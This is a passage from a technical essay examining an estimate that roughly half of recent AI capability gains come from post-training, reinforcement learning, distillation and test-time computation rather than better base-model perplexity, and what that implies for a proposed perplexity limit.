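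$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{genuine}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{genuine}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

λ is 0.8 if the noise has half the standard deviation of the genuine differences, and 0.9 if it has a third. The sample runs from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so the genuine differences should be large, which makes the upper rows of the table more plausible. The strong correlations between the three text mixes, which independent noise would have weakened, also support those rows. For the true trend to be zero, noise would have to mask more than half of the perplexity effect, which is hard to believe.

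Agreement between the mixes can rule out only errors that differ from one mix to another. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. Taylor and McCoy describe these differences as systematic in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, so anything the correction missed would probably affect a model's score on all three mixes. Larsen and colleagues describe other changes that could weaken the link between perplexity and ability. A developer might train for a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in masked words, or add data that worsen perplexity in ways light further training cannot easily undo. They were concerned that companies might game a limit, but a developer could make the same changes for ordinary engineering reasons. If such changes have become more common, newer base models are better than their log-perplexities suggest, and the date coefficient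 includes the difference.

Someone could use the published code to test for part of the noise. They would predict each model's log-perplexity on code from its log-perplexity on web text and its release date, then use the predicted value in the main regression. This instrumental-variable estimate removes the bias from noise that affects only one of the two mixes. If the date coefficient stayed near 6.9, ordinary measurement noise would no longer be a serious concern, although errors common to both mixes would remain.

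### Nineteen related models

A standard regression interval treats each model as a separate piece of evidence. DeepSeek's original R1 and its May 2025 update have the same base model, so any error in measuring that base affects both. Models from one developer also tend to share training data and post-training methods. If one of Alibaba's Qwen models scores above the regression line, the others probably do too.

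Correlation between models from the same developer makes the interval too narrow, though it doesn't push the 52% in a known direction. Ivanov reports no adjustment for it. Suppose the sample consists of six developers with about three models each, and that both the errors and the explanatory variables have a correlation of 0.5 within a developer. A standard approximation then multiplies the variance of the slope by 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, which raises the standard error from about 1.0 to 1.2 points a year. With only six independent groups, a cautious analyst would also extend the interval 2.57 standard errors each way instead of 2.12. The interval would then be roughly 3.8 to 10.0 points a year, compared with the published 4.8 to 9.0. Dividing by 13.3 gives 29% to 75%, without allowing for uncertainty in the frontier trend.

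Zero is still far outside that range, so the finding that models improved at fixed log-perplexity holds even under a fairly harsh treatment of the sample. But the range is too wide to support a claim that the share is closer to a half than a third.

In a small sample, some models also have a lot of influence. Models at the ends of the range affect the slope most, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine, would probably have been among the best base models in the sample. Dropping each developer's models in turn would be more informative than keeping only one developer's, because each run would still include most of the models, and a large change would show which developer's models were responsible.

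### Two groups of models in one ratio

The 6.9 comes from all 19 models in the regression, and the 13.3 comes from open-weight models that set records. These groups overlap only partly, because most small models never set a record and some record-setters may have no published base model. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the right share for the frontier only if record-setters gained as much at fixed log-perplexity as the other models.

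The 52% estimate assumes that frontier models gained 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity, as the 19 models in the sample did, but they may not have. If reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models, the frontier gained more than that, and 52% is too low. If small models gained unusually fast because developers trained them on the outputs of larger ones, 52% is too high. Ivanov could avoid the mismatch by also calculating the total trend of the 19 models. If that total were, hypothetically, 11 points a year, the share within the sample would be 63%, and at 15 it would be 46%, so a modest mismatch could matter as much as the noise in log-perplexity.

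The ratio also assumes that both rates were steady. Open-weight records rose by only about 8 points a year in 2025, and faster in 2026. If gains at fixed log-perplexity had stayed at 6.9 points a year throughout, they would have made up about 86% of progress in 2025 and less than 52% since then. In that case, better base models caused the recent acceleration, and a perplexity limit adopted now would remove more than half of current progress. If post-training caused the acceleration, the limit would remove less. The cause can't be determined from one straight line fitted to 18 months of data.

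### What a point of ECI means

The ECI's arbitrary unit cancels in a ratio only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's formula assumes that it does. On any given benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but place the models at different distances from one another. That would hardly change the models' order, but it could change the 52% estimate, which depends on those distances.

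Record-setters score higher as a group than the 19 models in the regression. If the index stretches the upper end of its scale, the 13.3 is too large relative to the 6.9 and the share is too low, while compression there would make the share too high. Epoch's published uncertainty range for each score takes the index's formula as given, so it doesn't cover this source of error.

The choice of benchmarks has a more predictable effect. Recent tests concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where developers can use reinforcement learning most directly because a computer can check the answers. An index built largely from such tests probably gives more weight to gains from post-training than an index of everything people want from AI would. The same concern applies to the apparent acceleration in progress during the reasoning era. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, the logarithm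 of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but these measures test overlapping skills, so they confirm one another less strongly than three unrelated measures would.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks also pushes the estimate up, but only if developers do more of it over time. If open-weight developers had trained for benchmarks equally hard throughout, every score would be too high by a similar amount and the trends would be unaffected. If the effect on scores grew by x points a year, both rates would be x points too high, and the true share would be (6.9 − x) / (13.3 − x), which is 43% when x is 2, for example. Epoch AI's evidence that open-weight developers do this more than others makes a positive x plausible, but nobody has estimated x.

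### Ord's objection to measuring on code

Toby Ord objected that OpenAI tested models only on code, which now gets more emphasis in training, so newer models could look better at predicting text than they are. Ivanov replied that the choice of text mix barely changes the result, and comparing mixes does test Ord's objection. If newer base models had improved by 0.005 nats per byte more each year on code than on other text, and one nat per byte were worth 200 ECI points, the date coefficient would be one point a year lower on the code mix than on the web mix. Ivanov found no large gap between the two, so a growing emphasis on code probably didn't distort the estimate for these open-weight models.

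The correlations between the mixes are weaker evidence, because a trillion-parameter model usually predicts both code and web text better than an 8-billion-parameter model. Differences in size alone could produce a strong correlation, even if newer models had gained a modest extra advantage on code.

None of this shows whether OpenAI's own curve would look the same on other text. OpenAI may have changed its training data more sharply than the open-weight developers did. Its test text also comes from a single company's codebase, with its own libraries and coding habits. OpenAI kept the test files out of training, but a model that had trained on neighbouring files would still have an advantage. Ivanov's public code cannot show whether that happened.

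Ord also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubted this but noted OpenAI's admission that it had little held-out data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity on the curve has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A single increase in the share of code would lower log-perplexity on code once, and sustaining the faster decline would take repeated increases. That favours Mowshowitz's view, but less than a year of data makes it hard to tell a one-time drop, spread over several releases, from a lasting change of pace.

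OpenAI could largely answer the objection by publishing the same 13 models' scores on other kinds of text. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that covers 546 domains of English and code, so researchers don't have to assume that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to another. The mix of training data is also still changing, and Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include.

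### Perplexity and correct answers

Comparing base models by log-perplexity also assumes that log-perplexity tracks what they can do. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Petar Veličković and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that this assumption can fail completely on particular inputs. The proof concerns a simple task in which a model must exactly copy a string of zeros and ones. It covers a broad class of transformers, the design behind most language models, and assumes that the model always outputs the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability.

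If such a model can confidently copy every opening segment of an endless string, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with nearly the same log-perplexity, because two very long strings can differ so slightly that the model gives nearly the same output for both. For example, the model might copy a string of 10,000 zeros correctly, giving each zero a probability of 0.999. If the last symbol were a one instead, the model might give it a probability of only 0.001. It would copy this second string wrongly, but the error is averaged over 10,000 symbols, so log-perplexity would rise only from about 0.0010 to 0.0017.

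The researchers saw the same pattern in a small transformer they had trained to copy strings and, with noisier results, in Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open-weight models. As the strings grew longer, the two log-perplexities converged while the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply. The proof rules out any guarantee that low perplexity means correct answers, but because it relies on specially chosen strings, it doesn't show how often perplexity and accuracy diverge on the ordinary text in Ivanov's mixes.

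Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* why better prediction can fail to raise a benchmark score. They studied five families of base models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, following each step of the calculation that turns a model's log-probability for the correct answer into a mark of right or wrong.

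On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to compare only the answers on offer reduced that share to 40%, and converting the results to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. This happens because these measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A larger model might double the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raise that of a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05, so it would now get the question wrong despite being better at predicting the correct answer.

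These were small base models by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and they didn't write out any reasoning. The ECI also combines many benchmarks, so erratic results on single questions should partly cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of tests.

More recent evidence supports perplexity as a guide to general ability. Kaplan criticises perplexity as the basis for a limit but calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without written reasoning. These relationships were observed when developers were trying to build better models.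 They could weaken if developers began choosing their training methods to stay above a perplexity limit.

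## What makes a model more capable when its base model predicts text no better?

Several techniques contribute to the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov measured at fixed log-perplexity. Some retrain the base model, which produces new weights (parameters), while others leave the weights unchanged and give the model more time or better software. None of them changes the log-perplexity that the developer measured beforehand.

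Measuring log-perplexity again after post-training wouldn't capture these gains either. A finished model has learned to write answers in a particular style, so it often predicts ordinary web pages slightly worse than its base model, even though it can do much more.

| Source of gain | Changes the weights? | Who can apply it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Yes | Anyone with the weights |
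| Distillation from a stronger model | Yes, in the weaker model | Anyone with the weights and the stronger model's outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | No | Any user who pays for the computation |
| Tools and agent software | No | Any user |
| Late-pretraining data chosen for reasoning | Yes | Anyone with the weights, by continuing pretraining |

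With a closed model, only the developer can change the weights, unless it sells fine-tuning as a service.

### A thousand worked solutions

A reasoning trace is the written steps that lead to an answer, including false starts and checks. Fine-tuning on traces trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a small set of chosen solutions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how few traces this can take. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used an experimental Google reasoning model to write a trace for each. They kept 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and used their traces to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model that Alibaba had released in September 2024. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

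| Percentage correct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After 1,000 traces, with forced longer reasoning | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions. The AIME test has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 8, then 15, then 17. The gain from 15 to 17 could easily be chance, but the gain from 8 to 15 is harder to dismiss, especially as scores on the other two benchmarks also rose.

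An assessment of the model's abilities at its release would have been out of date within about four months, although its base model had not changed. Training on the traces worked even though an automated grader judged only 53.6% of them correct, and training on all 59,029 gave no substantial further gain. This suggests that the model already had much of the mathematics and mostly learned a way of working. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

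The s1 experiment was also a case of distillation, because a stronger model wrote the traces, supplying whole solutions that the weaker one might never have produced alone. Training on more examples can raise scores further. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same AIME test.

A better teacher model can improve the result further. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the follow-up, s1.1, replaced the Google model's traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Muennighoff and colleagues describe s1.1 as the better model. How capable people can make a published model therefore depends partly on models that don't exist yet, although a shared limit might eventually hold back the teachers too.

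### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher if a program can check the answers. Suppose the correct answer to a competition problem is 204. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Two end in 204, so the program gives those a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

The training program then compares each solution with the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for a widely used method:

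$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here Â is the advantage of solution i, r is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to each solution's advantage. It then repeats the process many times with other problems.

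If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts would fail all eight about 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the base model, which has to produce some correct solutions by luck before training can make them common.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

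The researchers changed no weights to get the last row of the s1 results. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait". The model then often checked its work and corrected a mistake. The benefit levelled off after about six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

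$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, sixteen attempts give an 81% chance of at least one correct answer. This is very useful for writing a program that must pass tests, because running the tests shows which attempt worked. Without a way to check answers, the user has to use something like a majority vote, which helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

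Neither approach supplies facts the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at different reasoning lengths and reached the conclusion in its title.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, to separate the benefit of longer answers from that of training. He assumed that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, from Sonnet 3.5. For each benchmark, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far Sonnet 3.5's score fell below that line at the shorter length of Sonnet 3.5's answers.

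That gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length. It was 6 percentage points on the hardest MATH problems, 9 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on a mock AIME. Letting the reasoning model write more, up to 30 times as much on MATH, added another 28, 15 and 45 points, respectively.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI earlier credited training with about half of the gain. They attributed to training everything the reasoning model gained with its thinking turned off, but Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one in that mode. Ord's correction seems right. If Anthropic also improved the newer model in other ways, the boost from reinforcement learning was even smaller than Ord's figures suggest.

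However, Ord's split depends on applying the training first, at the old answer length, and adding the extra length afterwards. If the older model instead wrote 30 times as much before the training, it would probably gain little, and most of the improvement would then count as training. The s1 results support this. Even a majority vote over 64 attempts didn't bring the original Qwen model up to the level of the fine-tuned one. Ord's figures show that users must pay for long answers to get most of the benefit, but not that the training was unimportant.

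Critics of Ord also reply that gains from longer reasoning at test time can be trained into later models. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them so that it reaches the same answers with less reasoning. The extra computation is then done once, for training, instead of every time the model is used. Ord's data can't show how well this works because they cover only one step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord says that comparing generations of reasoning models is the more important next study.

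A newer model can also cost more per task because it is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. If last year's model did one-hour tasks at 5% of the human cost and this year's does eight-hour tasks at 5%, the newer model may cost eight times as much per task, but it has improved and is still as competitive with human labour.

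### Tools and agent software

A language model on its own can only write text. The harness around it can run a program the model wrote, show it the error message and let it try again. The harness can also search the web, open files and save notes when a task involves more text than the model can read at once.

Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of software bug 60% of the time. If the harness runs reliable tests after each attempt and allows three independent tries, the success rate rises to about 94%. Real retries help less because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same bug.

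Good software still needs a model that can use it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues that models learn single actions, such as searching a database or updating a calendar, more easily than they learn to coordinate them when each result determines the next step. It recommends training on whole multi-step tasks, which also improves the separate skills. Practising the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

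### Late pretraining, a borderline case

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower selection of text, such as worked solutions, that prepares it for reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested the idea on very small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

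Whether this gain shows up in log-perplexity depends on when the developer measures it and on which text. A measurement taken before mid-training misses the gain. A later measurement may show a large improvement on mathematical text and almost none on news articles. A perplexity limit would need to define where pretraining ends, since otherwise a developer could save its most useful data for after the measurement.

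### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. If it only brings out existing abilities, a developer that stopped improving its base models to comply with a perplexity limit would eventually run out of gains from reinforcement learning.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Each model had many attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage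 points at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had made good solutions more common but had also made the models' answers less varied, so some rare solutions disappeared. In the same study, distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

Other experiments also suggest that the base model already has much of the ability:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every one of them at least once in 64 attempts.
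- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from very few training problems, which could hardly have taught the model much new mathematics.
- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

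In the token experiment, the base model scored 10.0% on its own, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was alone enough to recover 35% of the gain. These results are easy to overinterpret, because each substituted token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The base model could carry out good plans, but it needed the trained model to choose them at the important moments, a skill the trained model had learned through reinforcement learning.

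One method for bringing out such plans without training has had mixed results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that favouring whole answers to which the base model already gives high probability matches reinforcement learning on single attempts. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this with their own models, it added 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH500, where reinforcement learning added about 13 for each of the three models they tested, and it gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, at least, reinforcement learning does more than make a model favour answers that were already likely.

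A model can pass the many-attempts test by reaching a correct answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that the benefit of reinforcement learning then holds at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

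Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that reinforcement learning strengthens existing skills but argue that this can create new abilities. If a task takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task only 0.2% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task 17% of the time. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the separate steps predicted success on the longer problems well.

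They count a problem as beyond a model if it fails 128 times in a row. A model with a success rate of 0.24%, as in their example, would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. So part of the dispute is about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. The difference between 0.2% and 17% is large for someone using the model, whether or not the lower rate counts as an ability.

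In some experiments, reinforcement learning produces gains that more attempts alone wouldn't. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range raised the models' success rate on a single attempt, but not the share of problems they solved within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised that share by as much as 42 percentage points on harder problems. Training on problems far beyond the models' ability didn't produce such gains, which fits the zero-advantage calculation. Reinforcement learning also carried the models' skills over to a less familiar setting when 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not when only 0.1% did.

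These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested common kinds of mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while experiments that find new abilities often use artificial tasks that the models have barely seen. Cai and colleagues did get gains on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But in each of three rounds they first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, so their result is better evidence for combining a little distillation with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

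Finding a new strategy seems much harder than extending a familiar one. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught versions of a small model to solve puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, and then used reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models that knew only one method never found the other, and they levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy because their method suited only half of the puzzles. Models that had seen both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of solution.

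Most of these experiments used short training runs and models with well under 10 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers can achieve. They suggest that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base model does reliably, as long as the base model has the necessary component skills and sometimes succeeds. With a fixed base model, gains could continue for some time as each improvement brings slightly harder problems within reach, but probably not in areas that pretraining left out.

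### How high can post-training lift a base model?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a practical ceiling on benchmark scores for models with a given amount of pretraining computation. It combines about 5,000 existing results with new tests of 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a curve that 98% of finished models should fall below.

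They chose 98% over the single best score because of cases like one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests its maker was trying to score well on benchmarks.

If the ceiling is stable, about 2% of the next period's models should exceed it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science questions and several kinds of reasoning. The prediction failed on the hardest MATH problems, where too many newer models exceeded the old ceiling, and less severely on a test of following instructions. Among the 2,400 newly tested models, the mathematics ceiling rose mainly for those with the most pretraining computation. If post-training does help stronger base models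 more, Ivanov's 52% is too low for the frontier.

The stability of the other four ceilings shows only that post-training did little to improve immediate answers, which depend mostly on what the base model knows. The researchers used the Open LLM Leaderboard's procedure, which scores those four benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. The model never writes out its reasoning, so the test misses much of what post-training adds. One of the four benchmarks is a version of GPQA, and the s1 model gained more than 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond with no extra pretraining.

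For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% in 2022, when the data begin, to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training doesn't explain all of these gains, because newer models of that size have usually trained on far more text and have better base models. Better methods and data can also lower log-perplexity without more pretraining computation, so a perplexity limit would restrict some of the progress that raised the mathematics ceiling.

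## Do figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show the same pattern?

Ivanov's estimate comes entirely from open-weight models, but a perplexity limit is aimed mainly at companies that keep their weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a log-perplexity curve, and Kaplan compared several models' log-perplexities with their capability scores. Like Ivanov's data, these figures show models improving a great deal at fixed log-perplexity. But the closed companies' figures suggest that the share of progress from outside pretraining varied, from close to 100% in some periods to much lower in others.

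### Equal log-perplexity, very different scores

Kaplan's capability scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report from oaoage, tabulates the examples. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same four scores for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
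| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

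GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close in log-perplexity that OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or on closely related ones. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

Dividing each gain by the time between releases gives a rough yearly rate:

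| Comparison | AECI gain | Days between releases | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 218 | 26 |
| o1 to o3 | 6.5 | 120 | 20 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 | 338 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 3 | 124 | 9 |
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 249 | 15 |

GPT-4.5 also allows a crude estimate of how much a better base model raises the score. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a log-perplexity 0.028 lower. If the base model accounts for the whole difference, each 0.01 reduction in log-perplexity adds about 3.6 points. But GPT-4.5 came out nine and a half months later. If OpenAI's other methods added 9 points a year over that period, the rate seen between the first two Sonnets, they account for about 7 of the 10 points, and each 0.01 reduction adds only about 1.1.

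By either figure, the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 accounts for less than one point of the 22-point gain, so essentially all of the gain came from outside pretraining.

### Why these rates are so much higher than 6.9

The largest reason is probably the arrival of reasoning training. The comparisons from GPT-4o to o3 and from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet both include this one-time jump, which Ivanov's sample leaves out. The only Claude comparison without it, from 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet, shows a gain of 9 points a year, not far from Ivanov's 6.9.

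DeepSeek's jump from V3 to R1 was 6.6 points. Subtracting that from each company's total gain leaves about 17 points a year for GPT-4o to o3 and 5 for the Sonnets. This correction is rough, because the jump may differ between companies, but Ivanov's figure falls between the two corrected rates.

Kaplan also chose these models to illustrate that log-perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. They are good evidence that such gains happen, but poor evidence of how large the gains usually are. Someone defending perplexity could have picked GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, where better prediction came with a higher score. A regression uses every model that qualifies, including unremarkable ones. Most of the period covered by Kaplan's comparisons also falls before January 2025, when Ivanov's sample begins.

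AECI and ECI points aren't interchangeable. Both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and their scores for o1 are close, at 142.5 and 142.67. But o3 scores 149 on the AECI and only 147.06 on Epoch AI's ECI. The AECI also depends on which tests Anthropic includes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a blog post by someone who now works on Epoch's index, notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 at earlier launches, and that all the values on the new chart shifted slightly.

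Comparing o1 with o3 avoids two of these problems, because both are reasoning models with ECI scores. The ECI gain is 4.4 points in 120 days, or about 13 points a year. If we treat the errors in the two scores as independent, combining Epoch's 90% uncertainty ranges gives roughly 7 to 20 points a year. Ivanov's 6.9 is just below that range. OpenAI was probably improving faster at fixed log-perplexity in early 2025 than the open-weight developers did on average, though one pair of models isn't enough to be sure. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was still new, and the first improvements to a new method are often the easiest.

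### Log-perplexity sped up in 2026, but capability didn't

OpenAI's base models improved slowly at prediction for most of the period since GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

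Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated from the data where the lines meet, which was February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fitted line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.07 over the previous three years. A drop of 0.12 means the model gives about 13% more probability to the correct next token, in the geometric mean.

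METR left OpenAI's newest model, which the company has not released, out of the fit, which seems sensible. OpenAI plots models by release or evaluation date, and an unreleased model has only an evaluation date. It would appear on the chart earlier than if OpenAI had waited to release it, which could make the recent decline look too steep.

The factor of seven is uncertain, but even the low end of METR's range would be a large change. Only a handful of models came out after the break, and METR found that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

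If perplexity measures what Pachocki thinks it does, capability should have jumped as well. The GPT-4.5 comparison suggests a gain of 1.1 to 3.6 points for each decline of 0.01. At that rate, a decline of 0.022 a year would add 2 to 8 points a year, and a decline of 0.156 a year would add 17 to 56. OpenAI's models should therefore have started improving at least 14 points a year faster, which would roughly double the trend at the closed frontier.

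The ECI shows no break at the corresponding time, and neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own combined measure. The MCI matters here because METR, unlike Epoch, builds its measurements around work relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's evidence on that kind of work. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is one reason an index might not show an acceleration, since the best models may already be near the top of many tests.

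### METR's explanation: how well a model uses a long answer

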